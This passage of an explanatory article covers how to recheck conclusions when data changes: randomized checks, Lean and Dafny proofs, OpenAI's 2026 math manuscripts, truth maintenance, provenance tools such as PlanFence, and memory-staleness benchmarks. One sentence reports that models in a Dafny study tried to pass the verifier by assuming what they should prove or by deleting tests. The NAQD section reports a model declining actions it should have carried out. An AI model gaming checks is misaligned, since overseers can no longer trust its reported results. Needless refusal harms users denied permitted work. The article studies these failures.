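where $s$ collects the terms that do not involve $r_j$. Suppose the checker draws $r_j$ last, when the other entries have already fixed $s$. The sum is then $s$ if $r_j = 0$ and $s + d_{ij}$ if $r_j = 1$. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero. The checker misses the error only if every entry of $Dr$ is zero, so the chance of a miss is at most $1/2$. Independent trials multiply, which gives

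$$P(\text{accept after } k \text{ trials} \mid AB \neq C) \leq 2^{-k}.$$

After 20 trials, the chance that a wrong product passes is less than one in a million. In exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes. With rounded decimals, the two sides may differ slightly even when the product is correct, so the checker has to allow a small tolerance.

The test takes little computation because it never multiplies two matrices. For matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, the textbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 trials take about 60 million. But the vector must be random, and the generator must not know it in advance. If the checker always used $(1,0)$, a generator could put anything in the second column and still pass.

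### Machine-checked proofs

A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, even though there is no data from which to recompute the theorem. Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what the proof has already established. The same rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so the check does not depend on the judgement of the writer or of a second model.

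A Lean file can contain gaps, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof and only gives a warning, so a reader has to look for that word. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's model Astra had generated them and that the Lean proofs of all ten contained no "sorry".

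OpenAI's next large release, announced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was much less uniform. The company posted new results from an internal model as 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

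OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean rejects a proof with this kind of mistake because the steps after the wrong sign no longer follow. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected claims, and one only updated a citation.

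The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised within days are about 2% of the release, but this is an early count, because reading the manuscripts takes far longer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that nobody has formalized.

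A Lean proof can be correct even if the formal statement it proves differs from what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that no clinic's wait rose, and writes this as "last year's wait minus this year's is at least 0 at every clinic". If the waits are natural numbers, Lean defines 60 − 74 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. The statement is then provable for any table, including the corrected one, in which clinic C's wait rose by 14 days.

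Programmers have the same problem when they prove software correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One of its examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list and returns its position, or −1 if the number is absent. It is easy to specify only that if the returned value is a valid position, the item there is the right one. A program that always returns −1 satisfies this specification, even when the number is in the list.

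Faria and colleagues catch such statements with test cases. For instance, a search for 1 in the list 1, 4, 4, 6 must return position 0, since the program counts from zero. Dafny has to derive that result from the formal statement, without using the program's code. It can't do this from the weak statement, so the test fails. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed both the verifier and the tests for 98.2% of 110 programs, after at most eight rounds of repair. The researchers also had to stop the models from getting past the verifier by assuming what they should have proved or by deleting the tests.

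Test cases reveal only the weaknesses their examples cover, so a person still has to read the formal statement. Another option is to compare two formal statements of the same requirement.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean has not checked any of the written argument.

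### When a language model performs a step

Unlike ordinary code with a fixed seed, a language model often gives different outputs from the same data. If a rerun on changed data gives a different answer, the cause may therefore be the new data or chance variation in the model's output.

Setting the model's temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Faria and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at zero up to five times on each of their 110 programs, without telling it about earlier failures. The first runs solved 48.2% of the programs, and the repeats solved one more, bringing the total to 49.1%. At a temperature of 0.5, the repeats solved six more, raising the total from 46.4% to 51.8%. These figures probably understate the variation, because the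 researchers stopped rerunning a program once it had passed and so couldn't see whether it would fail on a later run.

The remedy is to measure the variation on unchanged data first. Suppose a model reads the clinic table and recommends whether to extend the booking system. In ten runs on the first version, it recommends extending nine times. Treating these shares as probabilities, two runs on the same table disagree with probability

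$$1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18.$$

Running the model once before an update and once after it would flip the recommendation 18% of the time, even if the update had changed nothing.

Suppose that on the corrected version the model recommends extending in only three runs out of ten. Two runs on this version disagree with probability 0.42, and a run on the first version disagrees with a run on the corrected one with probability 0.66. The part that the correction accounts for is the disagreement across versions minus the average disagreement within them, here $0.66 - 0.30 = 0.36$. In general, if a run gives answer $v$ with probability $p_v$ on the old data and $q_v$ on the new,

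$$D_{\text{across}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{\text{old}} + D_{\text{new}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v (p_v - q_v)^2.$$

This difference is zero when the change in the data doesn't affect how often the model gives each answer, and positive otherwise. Subtracting only the disagreement between runs on the old data can give a negative result even when the model's answers have changed. For example, if the model used to recommend extending in 60% of runs and now always does, two runs on the old data disagree 48% of the time, while an old run and a new one disagree 40% of the time.

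Ten runs give only rough probabilities, so the checker should also test whether chance could explain the gap between nine and three. If it repeatedly shuffles the 20 recommendations into two groups of ten, a gap at least that wide appears about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap after this update, but a system that repeats the test after every update will sometimes raise a false alarm.

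The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep the model out of steps that code can do. A model can write the program that averages the waits, and once someone has checked it, the system can store the program and run it on each new version of the table. When a step needs a model, the system should record the model's version and instructions along with the output. If the provider has since replaced the model, the checker also has to run the old data through the new model. Otherwise, it may attribute a change caused by the new model to the clinics' correction.

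## Tracing which conclusions a change in the data affects

A system that records what each conclusion depends on can recheck only the conclusions that a change in the data affects. Researchers worked out how to store and use such records in the 1970s.

### Justifications that a program can follow

Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described a program that stores a reason for each of its beliefs, and he published a longer account in 1979. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, describes Doyle's program as an independent module that keeps track of beliefs for a problem solver.

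For each conclusion the problem solver draws, the module stores a justification, which is a list of the beliefs that led to that conclusion. A justification is valid if every belief on its list is *in*. A belief can have several justifications, and it is *in* if at least one of them is valid and *out* otherwise. When someone retracts a belief, the module marks it *out* and finds every belief with a justification that includes it. The module also marks as *out* any of these that have no other valid justification, then repeats the search from each of them until nothing more changes.

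Suppose the clinic system has drawn a fifth conclusion from conclusion 2, that clinic A improved. An inspector who timed the waits at clinic A later confirmed this in a letter. Clinic C then retracts its figure of 50 days.

| Conclusion | Justifications | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mean wait fell 12% | all eight cells | out |
| 2. Every clinic improved | all eight cells | out |
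| 3. Clinic D's wait fell by 6 days | clinic D's two cells | in |
| 4. The authority should extend the system | conclusions 1 and 2 | out |
| 5. Clinic A improved | conclusion 2, or the inspector's letter | in |

Conclusion 5 loses one justification but is still supported by the letter, which doesn't depend on the table. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for the method, which tracks whether beliefs have support, not whether they are true.

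The module also has to reject circular support. Suppose a press release repeats conclusion 2, and the clinic system then cites the press release as a second justification for it. After the correction, the conclusion and the press release would still support each other, so neither would be withdrawn. The module avoids this by requiring every chain of justifications to end in something other than the belief being justified, such as a cell of the table.

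Doyle's module holds one set of beliefs at a time, so it must retract one figure and restore the other to compare the two versions of the table. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a method that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The label of "the mean fell 12%" includes the assumption that clinic C's wait is 50 days, and the label of "the mean did not change" includes the assumption that it is 74. The system keeps both conclusions and selects the ones whose assumptions match the version in use. However, labels can grow very long. If each of the eight cells had two disputed values, there would be 256 possible tables, and the label for "the mean fell" might have to cover many of them.

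### Detecting a change and stopping its spread

A system can detect changes with a content hash, a short string computed from the data. Identical data always gives the same hash, and two different pieces of data almost never share one. The system stores each input's hash with the conclusion, computes the hash again later, and checks whether it has changed. This works even if the data's owner keeps no version numbers.

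The hash should cover only the cells that the conclusion uses, not the whole table. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) measured how many functions coarse tracking marks as suspect unnecessarily, using programs generated for the study, each with 96 functions to keep up to date. After an update, tracking by file marked about 88 of the 96 as suspect, but the update had affected only about 17.

The hash must also cover the value itself, not a reference to it. For example, a spreadsheet formula that points to clinic C's wait stays the same when the wait changes. Hsu and colleagues' program therefore follows references to the place that defines the value and hashes the content there.

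Tracing can flag more conclusions than a change affects, because a recomputed result may be the same as before. Suppose clinic A corrects its wait from 36 days to 38, and clinic B from 46 to 44. These corrections reach conclusions 1 and 2, and through them 4 and 5. But the mean is still 44 days and every clinic still improved. If the system starts with the conclusions closest to the data and compares each new result with the old one, it can stop at conclusions 1 and 2. Developers of software build tools call this early cutoff. It is safe only if the dependency records are complete. The system would still have to check the recommendation if it also used clinic A's 36 days directly.

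Early cutoff works less well for text than for numbers, because a language model may word the same conclusion differently each time, and every rewording changes the hash. To avoid this, the system can store the values in separate fields or have a model judge whether two wordings are equivalent. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested five models as judges on 2,000 pairs of texts, and they judged about 94% of the pairs correctly. A system relying on such a judge would sometimes stop too early and leave an outdated conclusion in place.

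A conclusion can also become outdated when a definition changes, even if the data doesn't. If the authority decided that "improved" means a fall of at least 5 days, conclusion 2 would fail on the first version of the table, because the waits at clinics A and B fell by only 4 days. The dependency record should therefore include the definition. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) applies this to the labels a model learns from. If a bank lowers its threshold for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between the two amounts need new labels. In Lamaakal's tests, the method traced which records a new definition could affect and reprocessed 14.7% of all records. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining the model. The reprocessed set included 94.6% of the affected records.

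### Following the links to the end

A conclusion can be several steps away from the figure that changed. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built a checker for long conversations, in which people often revise what they said earlier. A language model translates each remark into operations such as observing, hypothesising or revising. Ordinary code then updates a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. To find the claims that a retraction affects, the code works outwards from the retracted record $\beta$. With $\mathrm{Dep}(\alpha)$ for the records that claim $\alpha$ directly rests on,

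$$X_0 = \{\alpha : \beta \in \mathrm{Dep}(\alpha)\}, \qquad X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \{\alpha : \mathrm{Dep}(\alpha) \cap X_k \neq \varnothing\}.$$

The search ends when a round adds no new conclusions. If $\beta$ is clinic C's figure of 50, then $X_0$ contains conclusions 1 and 2. The next round adds conclusions 4 and 5, and the round after that adds none.

This search doesn't account for alternative supports. The checker from He and colleagues accepts a claim only if everything it rests on still stands, so conclusion 5 would fail along with conclusion 2. To keep conclusion 5, the map needs a separate record of the same claim, with the inspector's letter as its support.

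Following dependencies for only one step often misses affected claims. A study by He and colleagues tested retractions in 64 scenarios with correct dependency maps. One step found exactly the right set of claims in 13 scenarios, while the full search did so in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it received only the relevant chain of reasoning, and 61 when it received the full case file of about 51,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads). The full search was therefore at most slightly more accurate than GPT-4o here, but it needed much less computation, taking less than a microsecond even in conversations of 2,000 turns.

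He and colleagues had five models answer questions about long conversations, using either their checker or a standard search for relevant passages. The checker helped when a speaker had later revised something the answer relied on, with an average score of 0.249 compared with 0.202 for the search. It did not help when nothing had changed, with an average of 0.347 compared with 0.353 for the search. GPT-4o built the map from the raw conversation in these tests, so its mistakes also affected the scores.

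### A current agent with an outdated plan

The shipping agent described earlier held version 4 of the requirement but followed a plan based on version 3. Chen and colleagues make the difference precise by comparing three versions of each input $x$ that matters for an action: $F(x)$, which the plan used, $C(x)$, which the acting agent holds, and $H(x)$, which the owner has now. Then

- observation currency means $C(x) = H(x)$ for every such $x$
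- derivation currency means $F(x) = H(x)$ for every such $x$.

For the shipping agent, $C$ and $H$ are version 4 and $F$ is version 3. Updating the agent's memory changes $C$ but never $F$, so it cannot bring the plan up to date.

Chen and colleagues' program, PlanFence, checks a plan in five steps:

1. When a planner stores a plan, the application's code attaches the identifiers of the exact records that the planner received. Each identifier is a hash of the record's content and links, so changing a record also changes its identifier.
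2. Before an action with outside effects, such as shipping an order, the application declares which inputs matter. PlanFence notes which version of each input the agent holds.
3. PlanFence follows the links back from the plan. If the plan rests on a review, and the review on the requirement, it continues through the review and stops at the requirement.
4. It asks the owner of each declared input for the current version.
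5. It compares the three versions and decides what to do.

| Plan used | Agent holds | Owner has | PlanFence's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | allows the action |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | requests a new plan |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | fetches version 4 and requests a new plan |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | fetches version 4 and requests a new plan |
| no version found, or both 3 and 4 | any | any | blocks the action |

In the fourth row, the plan is current but the agent may have filled in details from its old copy, so PlanFence requires a new plan as a precaution. It allows only one replacement per action and blocks the action if the versions still differ after that. It never uses a language model to determine what the plan depended on.

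To test whether the stored links matter, Chen and colleagues used S-Bus, an existing program that checks the versions an agent has read during its own session. When one agent both planned and acted, S-Bus detected all 30 changes made between planning and acting. When a second agent inherited the plan, S-Bus detected none of the 30, because that agent had read only the revised requirement. After the researchers gave S-Bus the versions the plan was based on, it detected all 30. PlanFence, which recovers those versions from the links, detected 29, and the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

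A further test used 30 live tasks, each with a team of five agents and a requirement that changed after planning. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, and so did a system that keeps all versions in one shared store. An agent that only refreshed its memory failed all 30, but it refreshed after choosing its action, so the comparison favours PlanFence. In a separate run, another agent refreshed its memory before choosing and picked the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. None of those tasks succeeded, because a later auditing agent still had the old requirement and issued a wrong correction. Current data therefore has to reach every agent that acts on a plan, and PlanFence passes the checked inputs on to the auditor.

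PlanFence can miss mistakes in plans that are up to date. In a further test where the requirement never changed, two of the 30 recorded decisions were mistaken, and PlanFence allowed both.

### Checking before an action or announcing every change

Chen and colleagues compare how much data a system sends when the owner announces each change to every agent and when an agent asks the owner just before it acts. Let $\rho$ be the number of changes per action, $N$ the number of agents, $d$ the number of inputs that matter for the action, and $\nu$ the number of times the system checks them. An announcement to one agent costs $c_h$ bytes, and a query about one input costs $c_r + c_e$, where $c_r$ is the fixed cost of asking and $c_e$ the cost of the entry returned. Then

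$$\text{announcing} \approx \rho\,(N-1)\,c_h, \qquad \text{checking} \approx \nu\, d\,(c_r + c_e),$$

and checking is cheaper when

$$\rho > \rho^* = \frac{\nu\, d\,(c_r + c_e)}{(N-1)\,c_h}.$$

Suppose five agents share the clinic table and each action depends on one figure. An announcement takes 500 bytes, a query with its answer takes 1,000, and the system checks twice per action, before and after replanning. (These numbers are invented.) The threshold is

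$$\rho^* = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 1000}{4 \times 500} = 1,$$

so checking is cheaper if the table changes more than once per action. With 21 agents the threshold drops to 0.2, because every announcement goes to 20 recipients. With five agents and five relevant figures it rises to 5.

Chen and colleagues also measured both methods, with five agents, one relevant input and delays taken from a recorded mobile network:

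| Changes per action (target) | Delay, announcing | Delay, checking | Data, announcing | Data, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

At one change per action, checking already sends less data than announcing changes, but it becomes faster only somewhere between one and four changes per action. An agent that checks has to wait for the owner's answer before acting, even if nothing has changed, whereas announcements arrive between actions. The formula counts bytes, so it does not predict this delay. Chen and colleagues suggest announcing changes when there is at most one per action, and checking otherwise.

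By that rule, the owner of a clinic table that changes twice a year but informs decisions every day should announce each change. This works only if the owner knows who holds a copy and notifies them. Web publishers usually do neither, so an agent that relies on a web page has to check it for changes itself.

With one change per action, holding back announcements and sending them every second step cut the delay from 187 to 141 milliseconds, but 300 of 630 actions then relied on outdated inputs. Checking only the inputs relevant to an action safely reduces the data sent, as long as the application has declared them all. With 128 shared inputs, PlanFence sent 8.1 KiB per action to check one input and 81.7 KiB to check all 128, so there is no reduction when an action depends on every input.

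### Separate scales for evidence and freshness

EA-Graph, which stores what coding agents have verified, grades the evidence for each conclusion as unknown, partial or proven, and separately marks the conclusion as fresh or stale. A single confidence score can't distinguish weak evidence from old evidence. For example, a result that code calculated from last year's table is proven but stale, while a link that a model suggested this morning is partial but fresh.

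EA-Graph gives a conclusion the lowest evidence grade among the facts it rests on. If any of those facts is stale, it withholds the conclusion instead of adding a warning, because an agent might ignore the warning and use the conclusion.

A language model's output can never be entered as proven. If a model's output includes the claim that the recommendation to extend the booking system rests on conclusions 1 and 2, that link is entered as partial, and only ordinary code or a verified observation can raise its status. This prevents a model's guess from gaining authority just because another agent reads it later. Hsu and colleagues did not test this rule, because every fact in their experiment came from ordinary code.

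EA-Graph also tested a third verdict, "unprovable", alongside "affected" and "unaffected". If clinic C withdrew its figure of 50 without supplying another, conclusions 1 and 2 would be unprovable because nobody could recompute them. EA-Graph separates the verdict on a claim from the decision about what to do with work based on it, so a program can keep running on the last verified value while the claim is suspended.

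In the experiment, an agent maintained a program that someone had translated from a reference version. A new reference arrived without a list of changes and with some content missing, and the agent had to sort 96 earlier claims into the three groups. Some agents had EA-Graph's hashes, some had written notes on what had been checked and where, and some had no record. Hsu and colleagues scored how well each agent identified the claims it could no longer rely on, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed claims and false alarms. These are the medians over seven programs:

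| Model | Hashes | Written notes | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

The notes were complete and correct, but they did not preserve the content behind each check, and Haiku did not do measurably better with them than with no record. Sonnet often managed without hashes because it could work out the old values from the translated program. This was unusually easy because the generated programs were small enough to fit into one session. The hashes may matter more for strong models in larger projects.

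The perfect scores came mostly from the stored hashes, since in 13 of 14 sessions the agent simply reported the claims that EA-Graph had flagged. In the other session, Haiku had a correct list but reasoned that most of the claims didn't belong there, leaving only 22% of those it should have withdrawn on the list. In another Haiku session, the agent identified every outdated claim but broke the program while trying to repair it, and the number of tests passed fell from 520 out of 576 to none.

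### Finding a part of the input that is enough

Many systems give a model a long document and store the answer without noting which passages it came from. Lin and colleagues offer a method for identifying those passages afterwards. They call it "bolt-on" because it works with any model and needs no access to its internals. They developed it partly for journalists who extract officers' names from police records, where one case can run to 35 pages.

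Their criterion is that the selected sentences must reproduce the answer. If a model $L$ gives answer $A$ to question $Q$ on the full text $T$, then a selection $P$ of sentences from $T$ is a *verifiable provenance* when

$$L(P, Q) \text{ is equivalent to } A.$$

It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. A person can then read a few sentences instead of the whole document.

Asking the model which sentences it used is less reliable. Lin and colleagues reran each question on only the sentences the model had named, and this reproduced the answer 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Selecting the 10% of the text most similar to the question did no better, reproducing the answer between 49% and 78% of the time, depending on the documents.

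The obvious way to find a minimal selection is to remove one sentence at a time and rerun the question each time. For documents of about 9,000 tokens, this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. Lin and colleagues' program, BLIP, first looks for a small selection that still gives the answer, for example by ranking passages by relevance, then removes sentences from it one by one. They report that this costs about as much as the original question.

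A selection of the data that is sufficient to reproduce a model's answer is useful to a reader, but it is risky to use as a record of what the answer depends on. Suppose a model reads the first version of the clinic table and answers that every clinic improved. It might give the same answer if it saw only clinic A's row. That row would then count as a minimal provenance, and a system that monitored only that row would miss clinic C's correction. To decide when to recheck, a system should list everything the model received, even though this causes some unnecessary checks.

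### Gaps in the record and changes after the check

All of these methods fail silently when a dependency record omits an input. If nobody has listed clinic C's cell under conclusion 2, a change to that cell triggers no warning, and the result looks the same as when the conclusion still holds. Hsu and colleagues recommend building the record twice, once by analysing the code and once by logging what the agent consulted, and comparing the two. Agents in several of their sessions did this unprompted, and one found a shared function that no earlier session had listed.

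Facts a model remembers from training are harder to list. If a model recommends extending the booking system partly because it remembers a national target for waiting times, the target will not appear in any record, and a change to it will not trigger an alert. A partial test is to ask the model the same question without the source. If the answer stays the same, it may not depend on the source.

Logs also record the inputs a model received, whether or not it used them. This is acceptable in PlanFence because listing an unused input can only cause extra replanning or blocking. A system without logs has to infer the links between data and conclusions from ordinary language, which introduces further errors.

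Even with a complete record, a check can miss a change that comes just after it. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the requirement changed about 9 milliseconds after the owner had confirmed it, and the agent acted on the old version. This happened in one of 252 actions. Frequent changes can also keep the agent from acting at all. When replanning took two seconds and the requirement changed twice a second on average, each new plan was outdated before it was finished, and PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. With equally frequent changes to an unrelated input, it completed all 30.

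Asking several owners can also cause errors, because their answers come from slightly different moments and may never all have been true at once. Chen and colleagues leave these cases to other mechanisms. With a single owner, systems usually solve the problem by comparing the version and acting in one indivisible step, as a database does when it rejects an order because the price has changed since the customer saw it.

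## Whether language models notice that a conclusion is out of date

A dependency record helps only if the change appears in a source it lists. Suppose clinic C never corrects its cell in the table, but mentions in an email in early October that it is booking new patients for mid-December. Its wait must be well over the 50 days on file, yet every stored hash still matches. In many systems, a language model has to notice that the email contradicts the table.

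Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) tested a simpler version of this task in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected over 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. One edit raised the reported sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that Toyota had sold more than 5 million went from false to true. The researchers trained a fact-checking model on FEVER, an older dataset in which the evidence never changes, and then showed it both versions of the evidence for each claim. The model changed its verdict in only 56% of cases.

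A news article from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, gives a worse figure, with systems keeping their verdict for around 60% of claims. The article doesn't explain this number, so 44% is safer to quote. When the researchers added the Wikipedia edits to the training data, the model changed its verdict in 86% of cases.

That model processed one claim and one sentence at a time. An assistant today may hold months of records, and nothing pairs the new fact with the old one. It can err by keeping a conclusion that has lost its support (*under-withdrawal*) or by withdrawing one that still stands (*over-withdrawal*).

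### Conflicts that nobody points out

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on changes that users mention only indirectly. In its main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike.

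The definition has two conditions. Let $m_o$ be the old message, which supports the value $v_o(a)$ for some attribute $a$ of the user, such as how they commute. Let $m_n$ be the new message and $K$ general knowledge about the world. An implicit conflict exists if

$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a)$$

and no message after $m_o$ states outright that $v_o(a)$ has ended or was wrong.

The test has 400 such conflicts. A language model wrote the pairs of messages, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each pair sits in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, filled with unrelated conversations. For every conflict there are three questions, which makes 1,200 in all:

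- A *direct question* asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A *false premise* asks for a bike maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
- An *ordinary request* asks for a commute plan for this week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

Half of the results are for conflicts between two messages about the same fact, such as when a user who lived in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The other half are for indirect conflicts, in which a change to one fact undermines a different one, as in the broken leg example. Each pair of percentages in this table lists same-fact conflicts first and indirect conflicts second.

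| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% / 21% | 10% / 9% | 42.5% / 36.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

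The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the GitHub account icedreamc, in *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the test's code repository. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to the newest models. *MEME*, another memory test, suggests that a stronger model often isn't enough on its own. Six memory systems averaged 2.9% on questions about the knock-on effects of a change, and 1.4% on recognising that an old answer had become uncertain. Most stronger models failed to close the gap, except for an agent that kept its memory in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

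On the same-fact conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the outdated facts when asked directly, but resisted only 30% of the questions that took those facts for granted. A user who has overlooked a change will ask this second kind of question. For example, someone at the health authority might write "Since every clinic improved, draft the press release" without asking the system to check whether every clinic improved.

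Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one indirect conflict, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, and a sensible assistant might ask. Cases like this may lower the scores on indirect conflicts somewhat, but they don't explain why four of the five models almost always accept a false premise even when both messages are about the same fact.

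The test also can't measure how often an assistant drops memories that are still correct, because every scenario contains a real conflict. An assistant that drops old memories too readily would not score lower.

### Why indirect conflicts are harder

When a user states a new value for a stored fact, the system can overwrite the old one. *TEPA* (2026) compares this rule with a more elaborate method that revokes outdated memories, using 300 questions about single facts that had changed. Both got 89% right, and the elaborate method got 63% without its revocation step. Overwriting works only if the system recognises that two statements describe the same fact, an ability *StaleBench* (2026) examines. An update to clinic C's waiting time is easy to recognise when phrased as "clinic C's wait is 74 days" and harder when phrased as "clinic C is booking for mid-December".

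In an indirect conflict, new information makes an old entry out of date without stating a replacement for it. For example, a user who cycles to work might later mention injuring a leg playing basketball. The system must infer that cycling depends on a healthy leg, because neither message says so. Most memory systems may miss the old entry because they search by similarity of meaning, and a message about a basketball injury doesn't resemble one about commuting.

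Memory systems can also fail to update outdated entries that they do find. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems they tested, at 17.8% overall. When new information arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar entries, and in 60.5% of cases these included the outdated one. It classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update, so old and new information stayed in memory together. On questions with a false premise, LightMem later retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time but still gave a wrong answer in 99% of those cases.

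### Suspending the right actions

*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) gives the model a list of planned actions and the conditions each one depends on, so the model doesn't have to guess the links. The model also receives a series of events, such as a supplier's certificate expiring or a supervisor revoking a permission. After each event, it chooses one of eight options for every action, including proceed, verify, decline, withdraw and resume. Suppose action A needs a certain piece of evidence, action B can use that evidence or an independent alternative, and action C needs neither. If that evidence is no longer valid, the model should withdraw A and leave B and C alone.

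The test ran three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 350 scenarios with three versions of the instructions, for 3,150 episodes in all. Only one episode matched the correct decisions throughout. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had just lost their support. In the largest group of scenarios, the counts were as follows:

| Model | Correctly withdrawn, of 372 | Wrongly withdrawn | Episodes with an attempted violation |
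|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 | 21 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 1 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 93% |

Qwen2.5-7B looks safer in the last column because it asked for verification or declined more often than the other two models, including for actions it should have carried out. It withdrew hardly more often than they did. Its decisions on unaffected actions were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% and 73% for the others.

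Abouzahra also tested an extreme case, a script that declined every action. It never broke a rule, but it made the right set of decisions in none of 30 scenarios. By contrast, the three models wrongly withdrew none of 34 actions that still had alternative support, because they hardly withdrew anything. As with false acceptances and false rejections, neither the rate of wrongly kept actions nor the rate of wrongly withdrawn ones means much without the other.

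Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of correct decisions from 45–54% to 83–92%, depending on the group of scenarios. The share of unsupported actions that the model withdrew rose from 3–5% to 63–86%.

The new errors probably depended on the training examples, though there was only one training run of each kind. A version of the model trained on scenarios in which support sometimes survived by another route wrongly withdrew none of the 34 actions above, while a version trained without such examples wrongly withdrew 26. Training also unintentionally removed the model's skill at spotting fake authorisations. Qwen2.5-3B had flagged 114 of 150 before training, and neither version flagged any afterwards.

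These results don't show how well large models would do. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, had to follow a long rulebook, and could write at most 384 tokens per step, so they may have failed at following complicated instructions in general. GPT-4o, a larger model, found every affected claim in the 64 retraction scenarios described earlier when it received the relevant chain of reasoning. Large models can probably follow links that someone has written out, but STALE suggests that they are much worse at finding links on their own. Ordinary code can also follow links that are already written out, as truth maintenance systems did in the 1970s.

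### Four attempts at a repair

*STALE* also introduces CUPMem, which settles conflicts when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. When a memory is outdated, *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats whatever depends on it as doubtful. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes many possible conflicts in one step and verifies them in a second. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether a memory system detects a change and whether it then produces the right new value. In the paper's own system, ordinary code detects changes using stored keys that mark a conclusion for renewal when one of its inputs changes.

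| Method | Outdated items kept | Valid items withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| CUPMem, direct questions | 9% to 11% | not reported |
| PACMI | none | none |
| TRACE, on one of three tests | 0.5% to 1.6% | 1.7% to 7.4% |
| MemShift, key on whole sources | at most 0.6% | 99.3% to 100% |
| MemShift, key on cited records | 16.9% to 32.4% | not reported |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by these figures, and some of the rows look better than they are.

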